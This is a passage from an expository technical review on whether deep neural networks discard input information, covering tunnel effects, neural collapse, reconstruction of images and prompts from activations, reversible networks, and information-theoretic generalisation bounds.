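| ResNet-34 | 34 | 20 | 17 | 29 |

CINIC-10 has several times as many images as CIFAR-10, but the tunnel in VGG-19 began at the same layer for both. Networks trained on fewer classes, however, had longer tunnels. When Masarczyk and colleagues made the fully connected networks deeper, the tunnel grew but the extractor did not.

Inside the tunnel of VGG-19, the within-class scatter shrank and the class averages moved apart. For CIFAR-10, the numerical rank of the representations, roughly the number of directions in which they vary noticeably, fell to about ten in the fully connected network and VGG-19. The rank would be similar if each class had collapsed to a single point, because ten points can vary in at most nine directions.

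The tunnel forms very early in training. The rank of VGG-19's deeper layers dropped to near the number of classes within the first 75 steps, long before the network could classify well. The weights in the tunnel then changed much less than those in the extractor, but resetting them to their initial values still reduced accuracy considerably.

Compression reduced accuracy on other data. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then trained probes on their layers to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases the best layer was the last one before the tunnel. Accuracy then fell across the tunnel, along with the rank. We would expect this if the tunnel removes differences that do not matter for the original ten classes, since some of those differences matter for other classes.

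In another experiment, they trained VGG-19 on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five. Accuracy on the first five fell from 92.0% to 50.8%. They then trained a new linear classifier on the first five classes, which reached 74.4% when attached to the extractor but only 56.1% when attached after the tunnel. Swapping the tunnels from before and after the second round of training changed accuracy by little more than 1 percentage point, so they concluded that the tunnel compresses in much the same way whatever the classes are.

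### When the tunnel appears

The original experiments all used 32-by-32-pixel images. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the effect is general. They trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, and fitted 8,604 linear probes to their layers. For each network and each of eight other datasets, they divided the probe accuracy at the last hidden layer by the accuracy at the best layer, so 100% means there is no tunnel.

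On average over the eight datasets, 39 of the 64 networks kept less than 80% of their best accuracy, which Harun and colleagues call a strong tunnel. Another 13 had medium tunnels and 8 had weak ones. In the remaining 4 the effect was negligible. Several choices made a large difference:

| Change | Accuracy kept before | Accuracy kept after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding randomly cropped and mirrored copies of images | 64.3% | 78.4% |
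| Going from 11 to 17 layers in a VGG-type network | 89.2% | 69.4% |
| Removing the first two steps that shrink the image | 64.9% | 84.4% |

More classes also weakened the tunnel greatly, even when the total number of training images stayed at 10,000. More images per class had a relatively small effect. Higher resolution helped only slightly by this measure, which is relative, so a network whose layers are all poor at the new task can still score 100%. Resolution had a large effect by a measure that also accounts for absolute accuracy.

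Of eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, only the two versions of ResNet-50 had a tunnel, and it was weak. Harun and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis, proposing that the extractor gets longer as the training data become more diverse, and that the tunnel disappears if the data are diverse enough. This seems to conflict with *Absolute abstraction*, in which broader data make a layer of fixed size lose fine distinctions. Both can be right, since *Absolute abstraction* concerns the limited capacity of a single layer, while the revised hypothesis concerns how many layers a network needs before it can separate its classes.

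Harun and colleagues also repeated the experiment with two successive tasks, using ResNet-18 and 50 classes of ImageNet-100 per task. Exchanging the tunnels now reduced accuracy on the first task from 64.0% to 37.6% with small images. When they retrained on the first task after the second, accuracy recovered to 51.4% with the tunnel and 45.6% without it, the reverse of the earlier result. With larger images, the figures were 57.2% and 52.5%. The late layers of this network had learned something specific to their classes, in addition to compressing.

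Such disagreements arise partly from how the tunnel's starting point is defined. Masarczyk and colleagues based it on accuracy for the original classes. In one of Harun and colleagues' networks, that accuracy reached 95% of its final value at layer 14, but accuracy on other datasets had been falling since layer 9. Layers can therefore separate the original classes better while losing detail that other tasks need.

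### Controlling collapse for transfer

If collapse in late layers harms transfer to new classes, preventing it should improve transfer. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, split a network into an encoder, where they discourage collapse, and a short projector, where they encourage it. An extra loss term pushes each image's encoder representation away from its nearest neighbour in the batch. The projector has two layers, with fixed weights arranged in the symmetric pattern that class averages form under neural collapse.

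The researchers trained the network on ImageNet-100 and used eight other datasets for two tests. For transfer, they trained a probe to classify images into the new classes. For detection, the network had to flag images from outside its training classes, with the threshold set to accept 95% of images from within them. The table gives the results for VGG17. The collapse measure is lower when images lie closer to their class averages.

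| | Collapse measure | Transfer error | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 2.175 | 41.85% | 87.62% |
| Projector | 0.393 | 66.36% | 65.10% |

The less collapsed layer was much better for transfer, while the more collapsed one was better at detecting unfamiliar images. Tight clusters leave empty space between the classes, so an unfamiliar image is more likely to fall outside all of them. ResNet18 and a small vision transformer had the same trade-off. Wang and colleagues use their theory to explain the related practice of adding a few extra layers for the first round of training and discarding them before transfer. The theory predicts that the remaining layers are less collapsed.

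The evidence that reducing collapse itself improves transfer is weaker. Compared with an ordinary network, the new design lowered transfer error from 49.5% to 41.9% in VGG17, but only from 49.4% to 47.7% in ResNet18, and hardly at all in the vision transformer. The design also replaced batch normalisation with a method that does not depend on the other images in the batch. When the researchers put batch normalisation back into VGG17, the encoder was still less collapsed than the ordinary network's last hidden layer (1.40 compared with 0.77), but its transfer error was 52.0%, slightly worse than the ordinary network's. The degree of collapse alone therefore does not determine how well a layer transfers.

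### Useful structure before any merging

Measured by distance, early layers change the representation a great deal, which is relevant to Song and colleagues' claim that the first three layers of their deep belief network cannot extract significant structure because nearly every image still has its own state. In He and Su's networks, the first layers account for the largest absolute drop in fuzziness. In VGG-19, a linear probe comes within 5% of the network's final accuracy on CIFAR-10 after seven layers, and the main compression comes later. In Mouton and Davel's digit networks, the second layer's on/off codes were much easier to classify than the first layer's, although nearly every image still had its own code.

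Those networks all learned from labels, which might explain why their early layers arrange images by class. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) provides a closer comparison because its deep belief networks, like Song and colleagues' network, were trained on MNIST one layer at a time and without labels. The digits became steadily better separated over tens of layers, as measured by comparing distances within each class with distances between classes. This happened both when all layers had the same width and when they narrowed.

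This is consistent with the finding that the narrow tenth layer gives different digits the same state, because an average over distances can improve even when some images of different digits share a state. It also means we cannot infer a lack of structure from a lack of shared states, since resolution and relevance ignore the distances between states.

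## Whether the discarded detail can be recovered

Two samples can lie very close together in a layer without having identical activations, so we cannot determine from distances alone whether the differences between them are gone. A more direct test is to try to reconstruct the input from the layer's activations. Any detail this recovers was still in the layer, but if the reconstruction fails, the detail may be gone or the method may be too weak to find it.

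### Reconstructing images from activations

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, reconstructed images by starting from random pixels and adjusting them until they produced almost the same activations as the original. They found that several layers of convolutional networks retain photographically accurate information, although the layers differ in how sensitive they are to shifts and changes in lighting. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a second network, a decoder, to turn an ImageNet classifier's activations back into images. They could reconstruct an image's colours and rough contours from the higher layers, and even from the predicted class probabilities.

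More recent decoders produce much better pictures. *FeatInv* (2025) reconstructs images from late layers of two modern classifiers, ConvNeXt and SwinV2, with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The reconstructions looked close to the originals, but were clearly worse when the generator received only pooled activations, which no longer show where in the image a feature was. A good picture can be misleading, because a generator trained on many photographs can fill in plausible detail that the layer does not contain.

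Badger (2022), in *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, searched directly, without a decoder, for pixels that reproduced the activations of ResNet50, a 50-layer ImageNet classifier. From the first three of ResNet50's five stages, the search recovered a photograph of a Dalmatian down to the pattern of its spots. From the last two, it produced a dog-like shape with different spots. In an untrained ResNet50, reconstructions also got worse with depth, and the spots disappeared at the fourth stage. Training made the reconstructions from early stages clearer but did not restore the original detail in those from late stages.

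Badger found that the spots are missing because many different images produce nearly the same activations. A lack of units cannot be the cause, since the fourth stage has more than 369,000 outputs and the image only 268,203 numbers. The search often ended with an image that looked wrong, even though its activations were closer to the target than those of the original photograph with a little noise added. In the last stage of the untrained network, the image even became less like the original as its activations moved closer to the target.

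Some steps in a network completely erase certain differences between inputs. Pooling, for example, replaces neighbouring activations with their average or maximum. Other steps shrink differences much more in some directions than in others. If a layer keeps one difference at full size and multiplies another by 0.0001, a search for an input that reproduces the layer's activations to within 0.001 can still be wrong by 10 in the second direction. A failed reconstruction therefore does not show whether the detail was lost or only made very faint.

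In shallower layers, the detail can be recovered even from very noisy activations. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added noise to the activations before reconstructing 64 ImageNet photographs. In the lower and middle layers of the convolutional network VGG19, they still obtained close copies when the noisy activations had a correlation of only 0.3 with the originals. They attribute this to redundancy, because many units carry overlapping information about the same detail.

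Spiridonov and colleagues compared each trained layer with a layer of random weights that received the same inputs. On average, the trained layers' inputs were harder for a simple decoder to reconstruct in 10 of 13 networks, though the difference was often small. The researchers then copied properties of the trained weights into the random ones, one at a time. Copying the directions in which the trained weights stretch or shrink their input made reconstruction easier in 11 networks, while copying how often each unit is active made it harder in all 13. Training therefore has opposing effects on what the decoder can recover.

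Their scores also suggest that a decoder can recover a deep layer's own input well even when earlier layers have discarded much of the original detail. In the last layer of VGG16, the decoder recovered 98% of the variation in the layer's input when the network was trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but 75% when it was trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Layers with random weights showed the same gap, so it came from the inputs that the last layer received. With fewer classes, the earlier layers had probably left less variation to reconstruct.

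### A classifier that runs backwards

Instead of testing how much an ordinary network loses, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built a classifier that cannot lose anything until its final readout. Each block divides its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = S(b)

b′ = a + F(b)

F is a small network of convolutions, batch normalisation and ReLU units. S either leaves the values unchanged or rearranges them, moving neighbouring positions into separate channels where an ordinary network would pool them. To run the block backwards, we first undo the rearrangement and then subtract:

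b = S⁻¹(a′)

a = b′ − F(b)

F itself does not have to be reversible. Suppose F squares its input and S changes nothing. The values a = 5 and b = 3 become a′ = 3 and b′ = 14. From a′ we know that b was 3, so a must have been 14 − 9 = 5. Both 3 and −3 have the square 9, but we can tell which one b was because the block also passes b on.

After the last block, the network averages the activations over all positions, applies a ReLU and computes a score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network can lose information only in this readout. Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions and compared them with a ResNet and a RevNet, an earlier design with reversible blocks but pooling between them.

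| Network | Parameters | ImageNet error | Reversible up to the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 26 million | 24.7% | no |
| RevNet | 28 million | 25.2% | no |
| i-RevNet with wider layers | 181 million | 24.7% | yes |
| i-RevNet with layers the size of the image | 29 million | 26.7% | yes |

Running the smaller i-RevNet backwards from its last block reconstructed the original photographs with an error of about 3 parts in a million, close to the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

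The wider i-RevNet matched the ResNet, so a network can classify photographs well without losing information before the readout. Ordinary networks may still lose information, and losing it may help them. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the wider i-RevNet had seven times as many parameters as the ResNet. The smaller version's error rate was 2 percentage points higher, although Jacobsen and colleagues expect that more tuning would narrow the gap.

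The i-RevNet still drew images of the same class together. Nearest-neighbour and linear classifiers attached to its blocks improved with depth, much as they did in the ResNet. Small changes to an image mainly affected a few directions in the final representation. For a typical photograph, 1,000 of about 150,000 directions accounted for 80% of the squared effect, and 10,000 for 97%. The network discarded detail only in the looser sense of shrinking it. The effects along the other directions were still present, but many were so small that even slight noise could have hidden them.

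### Detail that survives but has no effect

The readout can also leave out detail that matters for the label. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) simplified the reversible design so that some of the network's final values are the class scores and the rest are not used for classification. This network's ImageNet error was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for an 18-layer ResNet.

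They then combined the class scores of one photograph with the unused values of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. A search for images with nearly the same class scores produced similar results in ResNet152, so the problem is not limited to reversible networks.

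In a digit network, the unused values contained so much information about the label that a new classifier trained on them did better than the original class scores. To see why training had not made use of this information, call the class scores Z₁ and the unused values Z₂. Together they hold all the information in the image, so

I(Y;X) = I(Y;Z₁) + I(Y;Z₂|Z₁)

Training with the usual loss function, cross-entropy, increases the first term. Once the class scores determine the label, the second term is zero, even if Z₂ alone would also determine the label. Fitting the training data then does not require the network to use more than one of several sufficient clues.

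Jacobsen and colleagues tested this by adding an easy clue to the MNIST training images. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the edge revealed the digit. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture. The test images had no extra pixel in the first version and randomly chosen textures in the second.

| Network | Test error without the pixel | Test error with random textures |
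|---|---|---|
| ResNet, usual loss | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Reversible network, usual loss | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Reversible network, extra loss term | 34.7% | 60.0% |

All these networks made almost no errors on the training images. The digit was clearly visible in every test image, and the reversible network kept it in full up to the readout, but when trained with the usual loss it misclassified more than half of the test images. The extra loss term, which discourages the unused values from containing information about the label, reduced the errors considerably but did not eliminate them.

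Another remedy, training a classifier to give the same answer after any sufficiently small change to an image, can make the problem worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that this training can make a classifier more likely to keep its answer when the change alters the correct label.

### Finer classes inside a collapsed class

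In neural collapse, the last-layer representations of training images from the same class converge to a single point, which looks like the clearest case of lost detail. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested how much detail remains. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels. By the usual measures, the representations had collapsed into five clusters.

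Each cluster, however, contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. Suppose the averages of two merged classes are 100 units apart, while the averages of the aeroplanes and dogs within one of them are 1 unit apart and each group varies by 0.1. The merged class looks like a point on the scale of the whole layer, but the aeroplanes and dogs are easy to separate when we magnify it.

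Yang and colleagues used this to recover labels the network was never trained on. They reduced the representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, and divided each merged class into two groups with k-means. They then trained a linear classifier on the original representations, using these groups as labels. It classified more than 93% of the test images correctly into the ten original classes, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. However, they had to specify that each merged class contained two groups, and they matched the groups to class names in whichever way gave the highest accuracy.

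The finer structure was still visible after 1,000 epochs, and more of it survived when the merged classes were more different. When a network learned the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles remained mixed together, but both were separate from buses and trains. Classes merged at random were much easier to separate. Yang and colleagues also found the structure in DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength varied with the training settings, so we cannot assume every collapsed network retains it.

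### Language models give different prompts different states

Language models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, called the prompt. Most use a decoder-only transformer, which computes a state for each token from that token and the ones before it. The state of the last token determines the prediction.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that such a model almost surely gives every prompt a different last state. In mathematical terms, the map from prompts to last states is injective, so no two prompts have the same output. The theorem assumes that:

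- The vocabulary and the maximum length of a prompt are finite.
- Every component is an analytic function, which rules out sharp corners like the one in ReLU.
- The initial weights are random draws from a continuous distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last states as a function of the weights. This function is analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume, just as x² − 1 is zero at only two points. (ReLU is not analytic, so it can be zero for all negative inputs without being zero everywhere.) To show that the distance is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights can be chosen to copy that token into the last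 state. If they differ only earlier, the weights can be chosen to copy the first token that differs.

Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same state. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that at least one pair shares a state is also zero. The last part of the proof shows that a gradient step cannot move a set of weights with positive probability onto a set with zero volume, so training almost surely never gives two different prompts the same state.

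The theorem does not establish how far apart the states are, and it treats activations as exact real numbers. A computer rounds them, which makes collisions unavoidable for long enough prompts. For example, a state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token takes about 17 bits to specify, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than states. Most of these prompts would be meaningless strings, however, so the calculation does not show whether collisions occur in ordinary text.

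Nikolaou and colleagues looked for such collisions in six language models. They compared the last states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no pair closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs. They also found none when they stored each weight of several models in only 4 or 8 bits.

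These results do not carry over directly to image classifiers. Many classifiers use ReLU and pooling, which can merge inputs exactly, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem. A classifier also only has to choose among a few labels, while a language model has to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Changing one word of a prompt can change which continuations are likely, so treating different inputs alike is more likely to worsen a language model's predictions than a classifier's.

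### From distinct states to recovered text

If every prompt has its own states, it should be possible to work backwards from the states to the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues did this with the states of all the tokens in one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so their algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token fixed and searches for the second, and so on, using gradients to choose which tokens to try first. In GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error in an average of 28 seconds each, compared with more than an hour when it tried the tokens in random order.

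Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2's last layer. It first looks for any vector that reproduces the state, then picks a nearby token. With up to 2,000 candidates for each position, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. A longer search with up to 10,000 candidates raised this to 97.5%. Most errors involved common function words, whose vectors lie close to many others. The wider search corrected most of these errors, so the states had contained the necessary detail.

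Both methods require the model's weights and a separate state for every token. Recovering a prompt from these is much easier than recovering it from the last state alone, which is the state the theorem is about. Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient algorithm for that case.

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained decoders to test whether the discarded detail can be recovered, and argues that "invertible" can mean three things. In the strict sense, no two inputs can give the same output, even if they are not real text, and every output must come from some input. Transformers do not meet this standard. In a weaker sense, only the inputs in a finite dataset must give different outputs, which is almost guaranteed. In the practical sense, someone must be able to find a way to recover the input from the output with a reasonable amount of computing,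 which Badger sets at about 96 hours on one V100 graphics processor.

To test recovery in practice, Badger froze a trained model's weights and trained a decoder of similar size to reconstruct 512 tokens of web text from the model's last state alone. The table gives the share of tokens the decoder recovered from transformers and from masked mixers, an alternative design.

| Training of the model | Transformer | Masked mixer |
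|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Predicting the next token | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Reconstructing its input | 33.5% | 77.0% |

Training a model to predict the next token hardly increased how much text a decoder could recover from its last state, compared with random weights. Badger's explanation is that the next token usually depends on only a few earlier ones, so this training does not require the last state to preserve the rest in a form that a decoder can use. A state of the same size can hold much more recoverable text, as it did in the models trained for reconstruction. These results are compatible with the theorem, because 512-token prompts can all have different last states even if a trained decoder can recover almost nothing from those states.

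### Usable information

Mutual information cannot express this distinction, because it measures what an ideal decoder could extract with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because an ideal decoder could decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone who cannot break the code. *Use and usability* (2026) similarly notes that a sufficiently complicated decoder could identify objects from the activity of the retina, so whether this information is usable depends on the decoder.

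Xu and colleagues therefore begin by choosing a set V of permitted decoders. Each decoder f assigns probabilities to the possible labels. The remaining uncertainty about the label Y, given the representation T, is the average penalty of the best permitted decoder:

H_V(Y|T) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y|T)

The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that T makes possible:

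I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest penalty without access to T. If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information.

In the earlier two-bit example, the label y is 1 when exactly one of the random bits x₁ and x₂ is 1. The permitted decoders compute a weighted sum of the activations and turn it into a probability.

| Activations | I(X;T) | I(Y;T) | Usable information about y |
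|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| x₁ and y | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| y alone | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the first row, no weighted sum does better than giving both labels a probability of 0.5. A ReLU network can compute y from the two bits, as ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If it passes on x₁ and y, the decoder can read the label directly. The usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while both kinds of mutual information stay the same because x₁ and y together still determine x₂.

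This does not violate the data processing inequality. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use. Usable information can also fall without any merging. If a later layer turned x₁ and y back into x₁ and x₂, the same decoder would again extract no information.

In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) used a small neural network as the decoder to track a ResNet-18 during training. The ResNet-18 had to learn only whether a CIFAR-10 image belonged to an even- or odd-numbered class. Early in training, its last layer also gained usable information about which of the ten classes the image belonged to. It lost this information around epoch 100.

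This resembles the fitting and compression phases of the information bottleneck theory, but it seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' recovery of the finer classes after collapse. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in how the experiments grouped the classes and in their training settings. Yang and colleagues also clustered within each merged class, which magnifies small differences that Kleinman and colleagues' decoder, trained on the whole layer, may have missed. The drop that Kleinman and colleagues measured therefore shows that their decoder could no longer distinguish the finer classes well, but the last layer may still have kept them slightly apart.

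## Whether discarding information improves generalisation

Merging could improve generalisation because it leaves fewer distinct cases to learn. When every image has its own state, the states alone are little help in classifying new images. If the layer instead sorts 60,000 training images into 1,000 states, an average of 60 images each, a few untypical images have little effect on a state's usual label. Most new images then fall into a state whose usual label is already known.

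### A bound based on the number of states

Learning theory turns this idea into a limit on the generalisation gap. Suppose a layer has K states and there are two labels. A classifier that receives only the states can label them in 2^K ways. By a standard result, the gap is unlikely to be much larger than the square root of the logarithm of this number divided by the number of training samples M, which is roughly √(K/M). A layer with I(X;T) bits of information about the input has 2^I(X;T) states if all of them are equally common. In 2019 Shwartz-Ziv and others therefore conjectured a bound that Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, give as

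gap ≤ √[(2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)) / 2M]

Here δ is the accepted probability that an unlucky training set breaks the bound. The table uses 60,000 training samples and δ = 5%.

| I(X;T) | States, if equally common | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 bits | 10 | 1.1 percentage points |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 9.3 points |
| 14 bits | 16,384 | 37 points |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 74 points |
| 17 bits | 131,072 | no limit |

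Removing one bit lowers the limit about as much as doubling the number of training samples, except in the first row. I(X;T) covers all images that could occur, not only the training images, so it can be much larger than 17 bits.

The formula treats 2^I(X;T) as the number of states, which is wrong if some states are much rarer than others. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) gives an extreme example. One input makes up 99% of the data, and more than 2⁹⁰ rare inputs share the remaining 1% equally. The entropy is only 1 bit. But if the labels of the rare inputs follow no pattern, a learner has to see a large share of them to get its error far below 1%.

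For inputs with entropy H and two labels, they proved that about

(2^(6H/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

samples are enough to keep the gap below ε. They also proved that some problems need at least 2^((H−1)/ε) samples, which is 2¹⁰⁰ for an entropy of 2 bits and an ε of 0.01. Fewer bits do make learning exponentially easier, but the guarantee is useless in practice when we want a small gap.

Tishby argued that rare inputs do not matter for images, because an image has so many patches that nearly all images belong to a set of about 2^H equally likely ones. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues reply that this holds only as H approaches infinity. A useful bound requires H to be no more than about log₂ M, which is at most 30 bits for almost all datasets.

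Kawaguchi and colleagues proved a different bound for layers whose weights do not depend on the training data. The gap is at most of the order of

√[(I(X;T|Y) + 1) / M]

where I(X;T|Y) = I(X;T) − I(Y;T) is the information about the input that has nothing to do with the label. In the earlier example of eight images, it is 2 bits if every image has its own state and zero if there is one state per label. The square root now contains the information itself instead of 2 to that power. However, the formula leaves out factors that stay nearly constant as M grows but may be large, so we cannot put numbers into it as we did above. These factors are also why it does not contradict the 2¹⁰⁰ result.

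### A bound that shrinks with depth

Zhang, Liu and Tao (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning*, derived a bound in which every layer that loses information reduces the average gap:

average gap ≤ η^(L/2) · √[2σ²·I(S;W) / M]

L is the number of such layers, and η, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much information a typical one preserves. I(S;W) is the information that the weights W contain about the training set S, and σ depends on the loss function. If η = 0.8, ten layers multiply the limit by 0.33 and twenty multiply it by 0.11.

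A network can have a small gap and still have a large test error. Zhang and colleagues warn that the training error may rise as more layers lose information. With infinitely many layers, the last layer has no information about the label, and the gap is zero only because the network guesses on both the training and test data. *Conjugate Learning Theory* gives a bound on the gap with the same property. The bound subtracts the information that the network has lost about the label, and so is lower when more is lost, because such a network cannot reach a low training loss.

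The theorem also wrongly assumes that η is below 1 for any layer whose input we cannot recover exactly from its output. If a layer gives the eight images one state per label, it loses 2 of the 3 bits about the image but keeps the full bit about the label, so the surviving fraction of label information is 1. Selective merging, supposedly the useful kind, can therefore leave the bound unchanged. Convolutional networks can also fit random labels with a generalisation gap of about 90 percentage points, so their information-losing layers do not guarantee a small gap.

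### An encoder that memorises the labels

The most serious objection to the bound with 2^I(X;T) is that training also determines how the encoder (the layers up to a given point) assigns inputs to states. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues describe an encoder with two states that looks up each training image and puts it in the state for its label. For 60,000 images in two equally common classes, the representation has 1 bit of information about the image and 1 bit about the label, which is a perfect solution by the standards of the information bottleneck.

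However, the encoder has learned nothing about new images. If it assigns them to states at random, the test error and the gap are both 50%, but the formula allows a gap of only 0.7 percentage points. The formula accounts for the four ways to label two states but not for the 2^60,000 ways to divide 60,000 images between them.

The objection does not apply to an encoder trained on other data, such as a network that learned its features from ImageNet and has only its last layers trained on a new task. Older bounds cover encoders fitted to the same training set, but they require so many samples that even the rarest possible input is likely to appear several times. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues suggest learning compressed features without labels. The deep belief network described earlier did this, so it could not memorise the labels, though its states could still be fitted to the particular training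 images.

### Adding a term for the encoder

Kawaguchi and colleagues repaired the bound by adding the information that the encoder φ contains about the training set S. For a trained encoder, the gap is at most of the order of

√[(I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S)) / M]

again leaving out factors that grow slowly or not at all. An encoder that has memorised 60,000 random two-way labels must contain about 60,000 bits of information about them. The second term is then about as large as M, and the bound no longer promises a small gap.

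The two terms usually change in opposite directions with depth. The raw pixels need no trained encoder, so the second term is zero there, but they contain all the information about the image. Deeper layers may contain less information about the image, but their encoders have more weights that depend on the training set. We can apply the theorem to whichever layer gives the lowest limit. The researchers stress that limiting the information in a layer is one way to control the gap, but not a necessary one.

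They tested the idea on 540 ResNets trained on samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, with different architectures, batch sizes and penalties on large weights. Using the lowest value over the layers, the sum of I(X;T|Y) and the encoder term had a correlation of 0.85 with the gap in loss, compared with 0.71 for I(X;T|Y) alone. The advantage nearly disappeared when they used rank correlations and averaged I(X;T|Y) over the layers. The correlation was then 0.85 for I(X;T|Y) alone and 0.86 for the best sum.

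The estimates of I(X;T|Y) used noise added only for measurement, so they mainly measure clustering. The correlations therefore support a link between the generalisation gap and geometric compression more than one between the gap and lost information.

### Compressing the weights

The second term connects the information bottleneck to an older idea, the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that allows the shortest description of the data, including the description of the model itself. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that an encoder cannot contain more information about the training set than it takes to write down its weights:

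I(φ;S) ≤ H(φ) ≤ H(θ) ≤ average code length of θ

Here θ denotes the weights, stored with finite precision. The first step holds because mutual information cannot exceed entropy, the second because the weights determine the encoder, and the third because the average length of a code cannot be less than the entropy. If the weights have a short code, the encoder term must be small.

Finding a short code for millions of weights is difficult, so Yang and colleagues use an indirect measure called prequential regret. It involves a hypothetical sender who transmits the training labels to a receiver. The receiver already has the images and knows the architecture, the initial weights and the training procedure.

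1. The sender transmits the first block of labels without a model, at log₂ C bits per label for C classes.
2. Both sides train the same network on the first block and use its predictions to encode the second. A label to which the network gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
3. They train on both blocks, encode the third, and continue until the receiver has all the labels.

The regret is the total cost minus what the labels would have cost if both sides had had the fully trained network from the start:

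R = L_preq − L_final

For example, 400 images in two classes can be divided into four blocks of 100. Encoding the labels in the first block takes 100 bits. If the network gives the correct labels in the next three blocks probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, these blocks take about 51, 32 and 15 bits. If the final network gives every training label a probability of 0.99, encoding all 400 labels with it would take about 6 bits, so the regret is about 193 bits. With random labels, a network cannot do better on average than a probability of 0.5 for each new label. The four blocks would then take at least 400 bits, and the regret would be at least 394 bits, even if the final network fitted the training labels equally well.

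Yang and colleagues divided the training data into 40 blocks of increasing size and calculated the regret for 540 ResNets on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100. The table compares the CIFAR-10 correlations with those from the earlier study, which used matching settings.

| Measure | Correlation with gap in loss | Correlation with gap in error |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;T\|Y), lowest layer | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Information in all the weights about the training set | 0.29 | 0.12 |
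| I(X;T\|Y) + I(φ;S), lowest layer | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The correlations on CIFAR-100 were also above 0.9. Three networks with strong penalties on large weights had negative regret, because they fitted less than 25% of the training labels.

These correlations are less surprising given how the regret is computed. The network predicts each block before training on it, so each block serves as a test set at that stage. The regret is the sum of these test losses minus the final training loss, which makes it similar to an average generalisation gap over smaller training sets. It can be computed without separate test data, but it would probably predict the final gap well even if compression had nothing to do with that gap.

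The theory behind the regret is also limited. Yang and colleagues proved that the average regret is at least the average description length of the trained weights, measured against the range of weights that the same training procedure could produce. The proof requires a condition that fails for networks that fit the training data poorly or memorise strongly, and nobody can check this condition directly for a real network.

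Their bound on the test error is too weak to rule out any outcome. Let C now be the number of ways to split the available samples into a training set and a test set. The bound rules out only outcomes with a probability below δ/(2C) under a random split, and a larger regret lowers this threshold. The outcome where the network classifies every training sample correctly and every test sample incorrectly has a probability of 1/C, which is above the threshold, so the bound allows a test error of 100%.

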